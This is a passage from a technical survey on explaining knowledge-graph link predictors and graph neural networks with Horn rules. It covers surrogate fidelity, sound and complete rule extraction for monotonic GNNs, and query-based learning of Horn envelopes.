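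Galárraga also infers from the rules that different predictors rely on different information. Of 47 relations (58 elsewhere in the paper) for which ComplEx has global explanations with constants, only three share any rule with TransE. The Chicago and Brooklyn rules illustrate the difference, but both link an American place to American nationality. Where thousands of rules overlap, a regression may choose among them almost arbitrarily, so even two TransE models trained from different random starting points might share few rules. Without comparing two such models, we can't tell whether the small overlap comes from the predictors or from the explanation method.

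### More rules than examples

ComplEx's global explanation has 112,000 rules for 58 relations, or about 1,900 per relation. At ten seconds a rule, reading the rules for one relation would take more than five hours. Without constants, there are about 41 rules per relation, which would take seven minutes to read.

Lonardi and colleagues propose judging explanations by both length and effectiveness. One explanation is better than another only if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one. They propose this test for sets of training facts, but it also works for sets of rules. By this standard, 112,000 rules with a ROC-AUC of 0.93 are neither better nor worse than 730 rules with 0.71. The 507,000 rules from clusters are worse than the 112,000 global ones, which reach the same ROC-AUC, unless coverage also counts.

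A reader could start with the rules that have the largest weights, but Galárraga does not report how much fidelity the top ten or top hundred would preserve. A small subset might be enough, since Eiter and colleagues found that a small share of AnyBURL's rules, chosen by support, keeps most of the performance in ordinary link prediction.

The surrogates may also be memorizing entities, because they have so many rules. The test set of FB15k-237 has 20,466 facts. With two corrupted versions of each, there would be about 61,000 labelled facts, of which 43,000 train the surrogates. TransE has 134,000 weighted rules, about three for each training fact. A regression with that many rules can often fit its training examples exactly, whatever the labels are.

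Galárraga measured the reported fidelity on held-out facts, so memorizing individual facts would not raise it. Memorizing which answers are popular could, because the same entities appear in the held-out facts and in the rest of the data. Suppose the predictor accepts 100 held-out nationality facts, 60 of them about the USA, and rejects another 100, two of them about the USA. A surrogate that ignores the person, and gives every fact about the USA one high score and every other fact one low score, reaches a ROC-AUC of 0.79.

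Thousands of rules that end in nationality(x, USA) could together have the same effect, since most people will meet the condition of at least one. If the predictor tends to give popular answers, these rules would be a faithful surrogate for it. But a reader who saw the Chicago rule would wrongly conclude that the birthplace mattered.

The 2023 paper does not include two checks that would show how much this contributes. One is to fit a baseline surrogate with a weight for each possible answer and no rule bodies, and see how close it comes to 0.95. The other is to hold out whole entities instead of single facts, so that no rule naming a particular film or person in its conclusion could be reused.

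### An earlier version of the experiment

The method had already appeared in a University of Namur master's thesis, *Explaining latent-based models for link prediction in knowledge graphs* (Latour, 2021). Latour used AMIE's rules and a regression to explain TransE on FB15k-237 and WN18RR, with global and per-instance scopes. Galárraga supervised the internship behind the thesis, and both works link to the same code repository, so the 2023 study extends the thesis and does not independently confirm it.

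Fidelity, here the share of the black-box model's predictions that the surrogate reproduces, was 0.941 over 8,755 facts from FB15k-237. On WN18RR it was only 0.487, with the surrogate matching the model on 20 of 41 facts.

TransE classified only 50.6% of facts correctly on FB15k-237 and 53.6% on WN18RR. If about half of the facts were corrupted, a predictor that gave every fact the same label would score about the same. A surrogate could then match it almost perfectly by repeating that label, without any useful rules. Latour does not report how many facts TransE labelled true, so it is unclear how much of the 0.941 is due to this. For award nominations, the surrogate agreed with TransE on 99.8% of the facts, while TransE was correct on 48.8%. Galárraga avoided this problem two years later by using ROC-AUC.

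The thesis also shows how specific rules with constants can get. With the relation names shortened, two of the global rules are

producedBy(x, Adam Sandler) ⇒ producedBy(x, Jack Giarraputo) and
celebrityFriend(x, z) ∧ actedIn(z, The Soloist) ⇒ livedIn(x, Los Angeles).

The rule about Sandler plausibly reflects two producers who often work together. Under the other rule, people live in Los Angeles if they have a friend who acted in one particular film. Latour was surprised by such narrow rules in a global explanation and suspected either a skewed dataset or a flaw in TransE revealed by the surrogate.

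The per-instance surrogate for the fact that Keith David is an actor matched TransE on all 158 facts in its test. One of its rules is that anybody who shares a celebrity friend with Nicole Richie is an actor. This rule can be consistent with TransE's outputs on those facts, but it is hard to believe that TransE's prediction about Keith David depends on Nicole Richie.

AMIE also found this rule with the friendship reversed, celebrityFriend(z, x) instead of celebrityFriend(x, z), and found a mirrored pair of rules about romantic relationships. Latour warns that such duplicates can distort the measurements. They may also account for some of the 193,000 rules in the later study, which used the same miner on the same dataset.

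### A sign in the formula

The 2023 results also depend on a detail of how the program turns rules into inputs for the regression. For a labelled fact A and a rule R with confidence conf(R), Galárraga defines the input as

sgn(A) · conf(R) if R correctly predicts A,
−sgn(A) · conf(R) if R predicts some A′ ≠ A, and
0 otherwise.

As printed, sgn(A) is 1 for both accepted and rejected facts. This is presumably a mistake, because the same passage uses sgn(A) as the label the regression has to learn. The sensible definition is 1 for accepted facts and −1 for rejected ones.

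It is less clear what the minus sign in the second line applies to. A′ could be any other fact that the rule predicts, or only the opposite verdict on the same pair of entities. For example, the rule livesIn(x, Denmark) ⇒ speaksᶠ(x, Danish), with confidence 0.8, applies to neither of two labelled facts about Dev. It predicts that some people in Denmark speak Danish, so other facts A′ exist.

| Labelled fact | sgn(A) | Input if A′ can be any other fact | Input if A′ must be the opposite verdict on the same pair |
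|---|---|---|---|
| speaksᶠ(Dev, English) | 1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| ¬speaksᶠ(Dev, Portuguese) | −1 | 0.8 | 0 |

If A′ can be any other fact, the rule about Denmark reveals the label. A negative weight on this rule would reproduce the predictor's prediction on every fact that the rule does not cover. Holding out 30% of the facts would not solve this if the program computed their inputs in the same way, and high fidelity would then be meaningless.

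If A′ must be the opposite verdict on the same pair, both inputs are 0 and the label does not leak. A rule that does cover the pair then contributes its confidence, positive if it predicts acceptance and negative if it predicts rejection, whatever the label is.

The phrase "some other fact" in the text accompanying the formula fits the leaking version. The large rise in fidelity when rules include constants also fits, since narrow rules leave most facts uncovered and would leak most. The results on WN18RR are evidence against it, because narrow rules would leak there too, yet the global surrogates scored only 0.51 and 0.55.

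Latour's version of the formula has no sgn(A), so the rule about Denmark would have the same value for both facts. But a rule that covers a fact would then count as positive where it agrees with the predictor and negative where it disagrees, which could reveal the label in a different way. Whether it does depends on whether A stands for the fact alone or for the fact together with its verdict. The published code would show which version the experiments used.

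### No replication so far

No independent replication of the 2023 experiment seems to have appeared by December 2026. Lonardi and colleagues complain that the field has no consistent way of evaluating explanations, which makes it hard to reproduce results or compare studies.

Sun and colleagues provide the closest thing to support for constants. Their method selects the facts behind a prediction using both path rules and one-condition rules that name entities, such as "anime films are in Japanese". They tested the selected facts by removing them and retraining the predictor. On FB15k-237, leaving out the rules with constants reduced the effect by 42% on average, more than leaving out the path rules did. But across all four of their datasets, path rules mattered more. When the method selected a single fact, the effect fell by an average of 27% without path rules and 4.5% without rules that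 name entities. The advantage of constants may therefore be largely specific to FB15k-237, where Galárraga also found it.

Wehner, Iliopoulou and colleagues (2026) developed the idea of local scopes further in *From Latent to Lucid*. Their method, KGEPrisma, takes a single prediction and finds the 40 training facts whose vectors are closest to it. It keeps those with the same relation, adds a corrupted version of each, and collects the chains of links around their entities. A surrogate then learns which chains distinguish the real pairs from the corrupted ones.

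KGEPrisma replaces the entities along a chain with their classes. A rule can then require that Alice knows some person who works with Bob, without naming that person. Classes are a compromise between variables, which can stand for anything, and constants, which can produce thousands of near-identical rules about different films. They help only where the graph has informative classes, and they could not distinguish Chicago from Lisbon if both were classed only as cities.

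Wehner and colleagues credit the local scope for KGEPrisma's strong results in tests that removed facts. They compared it with other methods but not with a global version of itself, so the benefit of locality alone is unknown. Galárraga's global rules had matched TransE on FB15k-237 with a ROC-AUC of 0.95. For that same predictor, neither KGEPrisma nor the other methods clearly did better than removing random facts.

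The test used predictions that TransE had ranked first, and most of these linked an entity to itself, for example Kansas City to Kansas City as a place. Wehner and colleagues think that TransE memorized these facts, but memorization may not be necessary. If the relation's vector is close to zero, the score −‖s + p − o‖ is highest for any entity when the object is the subject itself. The explanation would then be p(x, x) for every x, which has no condition for a rule miner to find, and removing neighbouring facts would not affect the prediction.

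## 2022 to 2026: the rules a graph neural network computes

For the surrogates of TransE, ComplEx and HolE, researchers chose the rule language in advance. When such a surrogate matches its predictor poorly, the language may be too narrow, the miner may have missed the right rules, or the predictor may not follow rules at all. A fidelity score does not distinguish these cases. For a graph neural network, researchers can instead derive the kinds of rules it can compute from its formula, because the formula determines which facts can affect a prediction. A program can then test individual rules against the trained weights. Researchers at Oxford have done most of this work.

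### Soundness and completeness

Let M(D) be the facts that a model predicts from a graph D, and R(D) the facts that a set of rules derives from D in one round. As before, the rules are sound if the model predicts everything they derive, so R(D) ⊆ M(D) for every D. They are complete if they derive everything the model predicts, so M(D) ⊆ R(D) for every D. Rules that are both sound and complete are equivalent to the model.

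"Every graph" includes graphs that nobody has ever collected, which makes soundness much stricter than fidelity. Suppose a network predicts properties of people, which these papers write as atoms with one variable, such as Doctor(x). It computes

score(x) = 2 · Doctor(x) − 0.01 · (number of friends of x),

where Doctor(x) is 1 or 0, and predicts Graduate(x) if the score is at least 1. Nobody in the test data has more than 80 friends. Every doctor therefore scores at least 1.2 and everyone else at most 0, so the rule Doctor(x) ⇒ Graduate(x) agrees with the network on every person, a fidelity of 100%. But a doctor with 150 friends would score 0.5, so the rule is unsound. It is complete, because nobody can reach the cut-off without being a doctor. If the network had no penalty for friends and also accepted lawyers, the same rule would be sound but incomplete.

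### Why maximum aggregation leads to trees

In 2022, Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, in *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs*, presented a kind of network whose predictions all correspond to inferences from Horn rules. The follow-up by Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023), *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog*, describes these rules more precisely. (Datalog is a language of Horn rules.) In its notation, one layer of the network computes

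h′(x) = σ( A·h(x) + Σᵣ Bᵣ · max{ h(y) : r(x, y) } + b ).

This network takes the coordinate-wise maximum of the vectors of an entity's neighbours, whereas the R-GCN adds them up. The matrices A and Bᵣ contain no negative numbers and σ never decreases, though the constants in b may be negative. Adding a fact can therefore never lower a value, so the network is monotonic, like a set of Horn rules.

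Suppose a network with two layers predicts Graduate(Ana). In the last layer, Ana's value depends on her own previous vector and, for each relation, on the maximum over her neighbours in each coordinate. One neighbour is enough to supply each maximum, so deleting the neighbours that supply none would not change the result. The same reasoning applies to the remaining neighbours in the first layer. The facts that are left branch out from Ana and extend at most two links, one per layer. Replacing the entities with variables gives the body of a rule. An entity that occurs on two branches gets a different variable on each, because the network combines vectors and cannot check whether two vectors belong to the same entity.

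The resulting rule is sound because further facts can only raise the value the network computes. In any graph where the rule's body holds, x therefore gets a value at least as high as Ana's. Every prediction yields such a rule, so the set of all sound rules of this shape is also complete. Tena Cucala and colleagues proved the converse in 2023, showing that every set of tree-like rules about properties is equivalent to some network of this type.

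Predicting links takes an extra step, because the network only computes properties of vertices. The 2022 version added a vertex for each pair of entities that some fact connects, and treated speaks(Ana, Portuguese) as a property of the pair (Ana, Portuguese). No fact in the small graph of people and languages connects Dev with English, so this network could never predict speaks(Dev, English), whatever its weights. The factorization model of 2015 had a similar limitation. Adding a vertex for every possible pair could allow the network to predict such links, but would make the graph much larger.

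### Sums, counting and inequalities

A network that adds up its neighbours' values can also count them. Let one layer compute

value(x) = σ( Σ Country(y) − 1 ), summed over all y with citizenOf(x, y),

where σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and let the network predict DualCitizen(x) when the value is at least 1.

| Countries of citizenship | Value with a sum | Value with a maximum instead |
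|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |

The equivalent rule is

citizenOf(x, y₁) ∧ Country(y₁) ∧ citizenOf(x, y₂) ∧ Country(y₂) ∧ y₁ ≠ y₂ ⇒ DualCitizen(x).

Without the inequality, y₁ and y₂ could both stand for Portugal, and the rule would apply to anyone with one citizenship. No constant-free Horn rule without an inequality, including any path rule, can express the same condition. If Ana is a citizen of Portugal and Brazil, renaming Brazil to Portugal in every fact leaves her with one citizenship, but any such rule that applied to her before the renaming still applies. Rules with inequalities go slightly beyond Horn rules but remain monotonic, since adding facts never makes two different entities the same.

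Tena Cucala and colleagues define the permitted bodies step by step. A formula is tree-like for a variable x if one can build it as follows:

- The empty condition and any property of x, such as Doctor(x), are tree-like for x.
- Two formulas that are tree-like for x and have no other variable in common can be joined by "and".
- Take new variables y₁, …, yₙ, each with its own tree-like formula φᵢ, with no variables in common and without x. Then r(x, y₁) ∧ φ₁ ∧ … ∧ r(x, yₙ) ∧ φₙ, together with yᵢ ≠ yⱼ for every pair, is tree-like for x.

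The depth of the tree cannot exceed the number of layers, because each layer carries information across one link. The limit on branching is less obvious for a sum, since a person can have any number of neighbours and all of them contribute. But in the example a third citizenship makes no difference to the verdict, so the network could add up just the two largest values. In general, a layer needs at most

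C = ⌈ (β − b) / (w · ε) ⌉

neighbours per relation and coordinate. Here β is the smallest whole number that takes σ to the required level, b is the smallest constant, w the smallest positive weight and ε the smallest positive value a neighbour can have. Each neighbour with a positive value and a positive weight adds at least w · ε, so C of them are enough. For dual citizens this gives (1 + 1) / (1 · 1) = 2. In a network with several layers, the calculation starts from the final cut-off and works backwards.

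A variable i links away from x can then have at most f · (L − i) children. Here L is the number of layers, and f is the product of the number of relations, the width of the widest vector and the largest C. The bound holds because the variable's neighbours can affect the result in only L − i layers, and each of these layers uses at most f neighbours. With maximum aggregation, one neighbour per relation and coordinate is enough.

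To check a rule, a program creates one entity per variable, builds a graph that contains only the rule's body, and runs the network on it. It repeats this for every way that variables could stand for the same entity, except those that an inequality in the rule excludes. A rule with four variables needs at most 15 such graphs. If the network predicts the head on each of them, the rule is sound on every graph, because any graph where the body holds contains a copy of one of those tested.

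### Networks without a single sound rule

This argument fails for networks with negative weights, because a new fact may then lower a score. In 2024 Morris and colleagues trained two-layer R-GCN-style networks, which have such weights, on three benchmarks and on graphs with known rules. They made these graphs by applying simple rules to WN18RR and FB15k-237 and adding the conclusions to the data, so a network that had learned the rules should reproduce them. The ordinary networks had no sound Horn rules in any of the experiments. This was true even of a network that was 99.66% accurate on a version of WordNet where most of the positive examples followed from rules of the form R(x, y) ⇒ S(x, y).

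The proof works in the same way as the example of the doctor with 150 friends. For each relation the network can predict, the program looks for a chain of links along which a signal arrives with a negative sign. If it finds one, attaching enough new entities to the far end of the chain pushes the score below the cut-off, whatever else the graph contains. One such chain therefore excludes every rule for that relation, of any length or shape. The program found such a chain for every relation in every ordinary network it examined.

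This is strong evidence that none of the rules is guaranteed to hold, but weaker evidence that they would often fail. The number of added entities may be far greater than in any real graph. A rule with a few far-fetched exceptions may still describe well how the network behaves on Wikidata, and Morris and colleagues suggest relaxing the definition of soundness. Unlike the original R-GCN, the networks also did not divide by the number of neighbours, and they used vertices for pairs instead of DistMult.

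One remedy is to set every negative weight to zero after each training step. A milder version sets only the smallest weights to zero, until more than a chosen share of the outputs provably cannot decrease when facts are added. The table shows results on a version of WordNet that contained conclusions of both ordinary rules and rules with exceptions.

| Outputs that must be monotonic | Accuracy | Added Horn rules that are sound | Sound rules with one condition | Sound rules with two conditions |
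|---|---|---|---|---|
| no requirement | 89.0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| more than 0% | 79.5% | 0% | 5 | 513 |
| more than 25% | 71.1% | 8% | 10 | 947 |
| more than 50% | 69.6% | 30% | 36 | 3,589 |
| all (no negative weights) | 66.9% | 52% | 31 | 3,042 |

Adding a condition to a sound rule always gives another sound rule, so many of the thousands of two-condition rules may be redundant. In all five fully monotonic networks on enriched WordNet data, there were between 98 and 100 two-condition rules for each one-condition rule, which suggests that nearly all the two-condition rules there are one-condition rules with an unnecessary condition added.

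How much accuracy a network loses without negative weights depends on the data. Here, networks that ignored the exceptions did worse on the training examples. On the three ordinary benchmarks, the networks without negative weights were more accurate on the test set than the unrestricted ones, most clearly on NELL data (91.9% against 60.4%). But this comparison is weak evidence about which kind of network is better, because the validation sets contained few pairs that the networks could score at all, which made it hard to choose a sensible cut-off.

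### Averages dilute every condition on a neighbour

The original R-GCN can divide each sum by the number of neighbours, which turns the sum into an average. Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, studied networks of this type without negative weights, which are still not monotonic. For example, a network that accepts people if at least half of their friends are doctors accepts someone whose only friend is a doctor, but rejects the same person after the graph gains two friends who are not doctors. No formula of first-order logic can express "at least half", so no set of rules is equivalent to this network.

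Few monotonic rules can be sound for such networks. Suppose this one is:

friendOf(x, y) ∧ Doctor(y) ⇒ Graduate(x).

If a sound rule predicts Graduate(x) for anyone with a doctor as a friend, it must hold even for someone with one doctor and a million other people as friends. The average over these friends is almost the same as it would be without the doctor. Since the network's output changes continuously and a score exactly at the cut-off counts as a prediction, the network must also predict Graduate(x) for someone whose friends include no doctor. The shorter rule friendOf(x, y) ⇒ Graduate(x) is therefore sound too. Morris and Horrocks extend this argument to all rules built from "and", "or" and "at least n neighbours". Simpler sound rules that mention only the properties of x and the existence of links can replace any sound rule of this kind.

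For link prediction with vertices for pairs, the remaining rules have the form

R₁(x, y) ∧ … ∧ Rₖ(x, y) ⇒ R(x, y).

Apart from the "and", this is the rule language of 2015. It cannot express even symmetry, R(x, y) ⇒ R(y, x).

The table shows the number of sound rules, averaged over five training runs and excluding any rule that a shorter one implies. LUBM is a dataset about universities for predicting properties, and the other datasets are for link prediction.

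| Dataset | Longest body checked | Sound rules with a body | Sound rules with an empty body |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUBM | 4 | 11.6 | 2 |
| WordNet with added one-condition rules | 15 | 22.6 | 0 |
| WordNet with added symmetry rules | 15 | 0.4 | 0 |
| WordNet with added rules and exceptions | 15 | 53.6 | 0 |
| FB237v1 | 1 | 136 | 29 |
| WN18RRv1 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| NELLv1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The symmetry rules that generated one of the datasets are missing, as the theory implies, even though the network classified 100% of that dataset's test facts correctly. By contrast, all of the added symmetry rules were sound for the 2024 networks that used sums without negative weights.

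One of the empty-body rules on LUBM was that everything is a publication. Publications in LUBM have no incoming links, so the network had to classify an entity as a publication without receiving any information about it. Further facts cannot lower the score in this case, so the network classifies every other entity as a publication too. On FB237v1, a small benchmark from Freebase, an average of 29 relations held for every pair of entities the network considered. A miner that looks only for rules with conditions would miss this kind of error, and a reader might trust its rules about publications even though their conditions don't affect the prediction.

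Morris and Horrocks can also derive a sound rule for any single prediction. The rule describes the entity's neighbourhood out to as many steps as the network has layers. It also requires that there be no other neighbours, since these could dilute the average, and a Horn rule cannot express this requirement. On LUBM such rules had 25 conditions on average. Using one of the short sound rules wherever possible reduced the average to 11, and only about 22 of 1,990 correct predictions had no short rule. As the short rules had at most four conditions, an average of 11 implies that the rules for these few exceptions had hundreds of conditions each.

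### Scoring functions separate the subject from the object

Networks that combine two entity vectors with a scoring function, as the R-GCN does with DistMult, can also predict a link between entities that share no fact. Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025) extended the analysis to this design in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*. DistMult and RESCAL, which uses a full matrix for each relation, become monotonic if their numbers are non-negative. TransE cannot become monotonic because its formula adds the subject's vector and subtracts the object's.

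The equivalent rules have the form φₓ ∧ φᵧ ⇒ R(x, y), where φₓ is a tree around the subject, φᵧ is a tree around the object, and the two have no variable in common. A path rule, however, needs a shared variable. Consider

bornIn(x, z) ∧ inCountry(z, y) ⇒ nationality(x, y)

on a graph with only four facts: Ana was born in Lisbon, Lisbon is in Portugal, Ben was born in London, and London is in the UK. All entities start with the same vector, so Portugal and the UK end up with the same vector as well. If the network predicts that Ana is Portuguese, it must also predict that she is British. The path rule can thus be sound only if a more general, disconnected rule is sound too, such as

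bornIn(x, z₁) ∧ inCountry(z₂, y) ⇒ nationality(x, y).

As with TransE's mother-in-law rules, a surrogate could list the path rule and miss the disconnected one. DistMult adds a further error because its score does not change when subject and object switch places. Any sound rule that predicts parentOf(x, y) therefore comes with another that predicts parentOf(y, x) from the same body.

The experiments with maximum aggregation gave results such as these:

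| Dataset and scoring function | Accuracy, unrestricted | Accuracy, monotonic | Sound one-condition rules | Possible one-condition rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet with added one-condition rules, DistMult | 89.9% | 85.1% | 171 | 605 |
| WordNet with added one-condition rules, RESCAL | 92.7% | 88.6% | 104 | 605 |
| FB237v1, DistMult | 55.6% | 81.9% | 35,366 | 162,000 |
| FB237v1, RESCAL | 58.8% | 91.0% | 4,797 | 162,000 |
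| NELLv1, NAM | 65.5% | 53.2% | 970 | 980 |

A model can have many sound rules because it accepts too many facts, since every rule is sound for a model that accepts everything. NAM, whose scoring function is a small neural network, accepted every true fact in the NELL test set and almost every false one. On FB237v1, RESCAL had far fewer sound rules than DistMult and was more accurate. The large gains over the unrestricted models on this dataset should be treated with some caution. Those models accepted about 97% of the true facts but had a precision of only 53–55%, so their cut-offs were probably too low for the test set.

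### The cost of finding every rule

All these theorems promise a finite list of candidates, but the list may be too long to use. Tena Cucala and colleagues bound the number of tree-like bodies without inequalities by

(c · 2^δ)^(f^d · (d + 1)!),

where c is the number of relations, δ the number of properties, d the depth and f the branching factor. With two relations, two properties, vectors of width two and two layers, the bound is 8⁹⁶, or about 5 × 10⁸⁶. It is a generous upper limit, but no program could work through even a tiny fraction of such a list. The 2023 paper offers its procedure as a proof that extraction is possible in principle.

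In practice, programs stop at rules with one or two conditions. In the experiments with scoring functions, there were 405 possible rules with one condition and 49,572 with two on WN18RRv1, and 980 with one and 186,592 with two on NELLv1. At the same rate of growth per relation, FB237v1 would go from 162,000 rules with one condition to roughly 400 million with two, and Morris and colleagues did not attempt the two-condition rules there. For the simple rules for averages, 11 relations and the four kinds of link between pairs give 11 × 2¹⁵ = 360,448 possible rules, few enough to check them all. The 237 relations of Freebase would give about 8 × 10⁷⁴.

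Stopping early keeps the rules sound but gives up completeness. How much this matters depends on the network. In the 2022 experiments, rules with at most two conditions accounted for almost all the predictions.

### Marking the source

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Expressivity of GNN in Rule Learning*, had already found that the R-GCN and a similar network, CompGCN, can learn only rules whose conditions on x and y are disconnected. They also explained why newer networks such as NBFNet, RED-GNN and A*Net avoid this limit. To answer nationality(Ana, ?), these networks first mark Ana with a starting vector that distinguishes her from every other entity. Messages then spread through the graph, and the network scores each candidate from that candidate's final vector. Lisbon's vector comes to encode that the marked person was born there, and Portugal's vector comes to encode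 that the person's birthplace is in Portugal. The UK receives no such signal, so the network can tell the two countries apart.

With a marked source, a network can compute chains no longer than its number of layers, chains with side conditions on the entities along the way, and combinations of several chains from x to y. It can also compute the rule that a doctor trained and works at the same hospital, because both links lead from the hospital back to the one marked person. Some formulas with negation can be computed too. Suitable weights exist for all of these, but training may not find them.

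But the network cannot learn a rule in which the path splits at an unmarked entity and joins again at y. An example is

worksFor(x, z) ∧ hasOffice(z, u) ∧ inCity(u, y) ∧ hasFactory(z, v) ∧ inCity(v, y) ⇒ livesIn(x, y),

or in words: people live where their employer has both an office and a factory. Suppose Ana works for two firms, A and B. In one graph, firm A has its office and factory in Lisbon, and firm B has both in Porto. In another, each firm has its office in one of the cities and its factory in the other, with firm A's office in Lisbon and firm B's in Porto. The rule applies only to the first graph. In both graphs, however, Lisbon contains one office and one factory, each belonging to a firm that employs Ana. The network therefore computes the same vector for Lisbon both times.

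Qiu and colleagues solve this by also giving a unique starting vector to every entity whose number of outgoing links exceeds a threshold. If firm A has such a vector, the network can learn the rule for firm A, but the rule then contains firm A as a constant. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Logical Expressiveness in Graph Neural Networks via Path-Neighbor Aggregation*, point out that such a rule covers fewer cases than one with a variable, and that unique vectors are hard to use on graphs with new entities. Lowering the threshold lets the network express more rules but makes it generalize worse, so Qiu and colleagues tune the threshold for each dataset.

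Yu and colleagues leave the entities unlabelled. After the usual rounds of messages, their network, PN-GNN, groups the entities on the paths between the source and each candidate by their distances from both ends, combines the vectors in each group and adds the result to the candidate's vector. They prove that this makes the network strictly more expressive. Whether it helps with Ana's employers depends on how the network combines the vectors. Firm A is the only employer on the paths to Lisbon in the first graph, while both firms are on those paths in the second. But the two firms have identical vectors, so taking their maximum, minimum or mean, the options the paper lists, gives the same result as one firm alone, whereas a sum would give a different one.

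### Rule learners whose rules do not match their predictions

Some neural models are supposed to need no surrogate because they learn rules directly. *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (2017) introduced Neural-LP, which learns path rules and their confidences together by gradually adjusting numerical weights. *DRUM* (2019) introduced a successor, also called DRUM. Both models output readable rules, but Morris and colleagues report that work from 2022 and 2023 showed these rules to be neither sound nor complete for the models that produced them.

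Part of the reason, according to *GLIDR* (2025), is that both models count paths and mix different chains of reasoning into one score. Suppose a model adds 0.3 for each path that matches

colleagueOf(x, z) ∧ speaks(z, y) ⇒ speaks(x, y)

and predicts a fact when its score reaches 0.5. For someone with one English-speaking colleague, the rule derives that the person speaks English, but the model's score is only 0.3. The rule is unsound. Leaving it out makes the list incomplete, because two such colleagues bring the score to 0.6. An accurate rule would require two different colleagues, which takes an inequality that path rules lack.

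Neural-LP has another weakness, easily confused with this one. *DRUM* proves that its second most confident rule must share a condition with the first, so "a brother is a son" gets high confidence just because "brother" also occurs in the best rule for sons. This rule is false about families, but it may describe the model correctly. DRUM removes the restriction, and human annotators who did not know which system produced the rules found more correct rules before the first error in DRUM's lists.

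Researchers have since adapted both models so that the extracted rules are sound and complete. Extracting rules from *GLIDR*, which learns rules with branches and cycles, still takes trial and error. Its program keeps only the highest-weighted relations at each position, and no single way of choosing them worked best for all rules. One extracted rule for "niece" mixes the conditions for an uncle with those for an aunt.

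## 2018 to 2026: logic that Horn rules cannot state

Branches, cycles and named entities let the body of a Horn rule require more, but they don't let a rule conclude "one or the other" or depend on the absence of a fact. Some link predictors do depend on absent facts. *A\*Net and NBFNet Learn Negative Patterns on Knowledge Graphs* (Betz, Stelzner and colleagues, 2024) attributes about half of these two networks' lead over mined rules on FB15k-237 and WN18RR to such patterns. The limits of Horn rules are easiest to see in propositional logic, which has no entities or relations, only statements that are true or false.

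### What the Horn envelope leaves out

Given two statements, a and b, we can describe a situation by the set of statements that are true in it. The formula "a or b" allows the situations {a}, {b} and {a, b}, but excludes the empty situation ∅, in which neither is true.

Horn rules cannot allow both {a} and {b} while excluding ∅, which is their intersection. Any set of Horn rules that allows two situations also allows their intersection, in which only the shared statements are true. If the intersection contains the body of a rule, both situations contain that body, so both contain the head, and so does the intersection.

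*Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* (Blum, Koudijs and colleagues, 2023) defines the Horn envelope of a formula as the strongest set of Horn rules that the formula implies. The envelope allows only the situations that the formula allows and their intersections. In this literature, a rule may also have the head "false", which means that its body never holds.

| Formula | Situations it allows | Added by the envelope | Horn envelope |
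|---|---|---|---|
| a implies b | ∅, {b}, {a, b} | none | a ⇒ b |
| exactly one of a and b | {a}, {b} | ∅ | a ∧ b ⇒ false |
| a or b | {a}, {b}, {a, b} | ∅ | no rules |

For "a or b", the strongest Horn theory says nothing at all.

Horn rules can express an "or" among the conditions. If a predictor accepts whenever a or b is true, the two rules a ⇒ accept and b ⇒ accept express this. Horn rules cannot express that it accepts only in these cases, because that would take the rule accept ⇒ a or b, which has an "or" in its conclusion.

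The loss can be much larger for a single unit of a neural network. Suppose a unit has 25 on/off inputs and accepts when at least 13 are on. It accepts every situation with exactly 24 inputs on, and intersecting those situations produces every situation with fewer inputs on. The envelope of the accepted situations therefore contains no rules, although the unit rejects half of all situations, about 16.8 million. Rules with "accept" as their head can describe the unit, but this takes 5,200,300 rules, one for each choice of 13 inputs.

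### Learning an envelope by asking questions

A program that explains a black box can choose which inputs to try, unlike one that learns from a fixed dataset. In 1992 Angluin, Frazier and Pitt published an algorithm that uses this freedom to learn Horn rules. In a membership query, the algorithm asks whether the black box accepts a particular situation. In an equivalence query, it asks whether its current rules match the black box everywhere and, if not, asks for a situation where they differ.

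Suppose a language model never writes "he" about a nurse, and so rejects every description of a male nurse. The program starts with no rules, so it allows every description. If the first mismatch is {nurse, male, Africa}, it adds the rule nurse ∧ male ∧ Africa ⇒ false. If the next is {nurse, male, Europe}, it takes the intersection, {nurse, male}, and uses a membership query to check whether the model rejects this too. The model does, so the program shortens the rule to nurse ∧ male ⇒ false. When the model accepts a description that a rule forbids, the program weakens the rule just enough to allow it.

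*Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries* (Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov, 2018) gives upper bounds on the number of queries used to learn a black box that is equivalent to m Horn clauses over n statements. The number of equivalence queries grows at most in proportion to mn, and the number of membership queries at most in proportion to m²n. For 5 clauses and 26 statements, these products are 130 and 650, compared with 67 million possible situations. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) cites the result that no efficient program can reliably learn an approximately correct Horn formula from random examples alone unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which is considered unlikely.

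If the black box isn't equivalent to any set of Horn rules, the 1992 algorithm may run forever. For example, suppose the black box is again "a or b". The algorithm starts with no rules, so it accepts ∅, which the black box rejects. To fix this mismatch, it adds a rule that rejects every situation. Because the black box accepts {a}, the algorithm weakens the rule to "a is always true". It then removes the rule because the black box also accepts {b}. The algorithm now accepts ∅ again, and the cycle can repeat.

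Blum and colleagues' version stores the accepted situations. No Horn rule can exclude ∅ without also excluding {a} or {b}, so once it has stored both, it excludes ∅ with a separate non-Horn rule, here "a or b" itself, and leaves that rule out of the final envelope. They prove that the number of equivalence queries is at most proportional to n(m + k) and the number of membership queries to n(m + k)², where m is the size of the envelope and k is the number of situations that the envelope allows but the black box rejects. For the unit with 25 inputs, k is 16.8 million. They also prove that learning envelopes efficiently is at least as hard as learning arbitrary formulas built from "and", "or" and "not" in a standard form, a problem with no known efficient solution.

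Equivalence queries are also difficult, because nobody can compare a set of rules with a neural network on every input. Programs therefore test the rules on random inputs and stop when they find no mismatch. Borchmann and colleagues warn that this can make very poor rules look good. If a black box accepts only a tiny share of inputs, the single rule "nothing is possible" agrees with it on almost every input, just as a surrogate that rejects everything can have high fidelity. Their stricter test picks a random set of statements and checks whether the learned rules and the true envelope derive the same conclusions from it.

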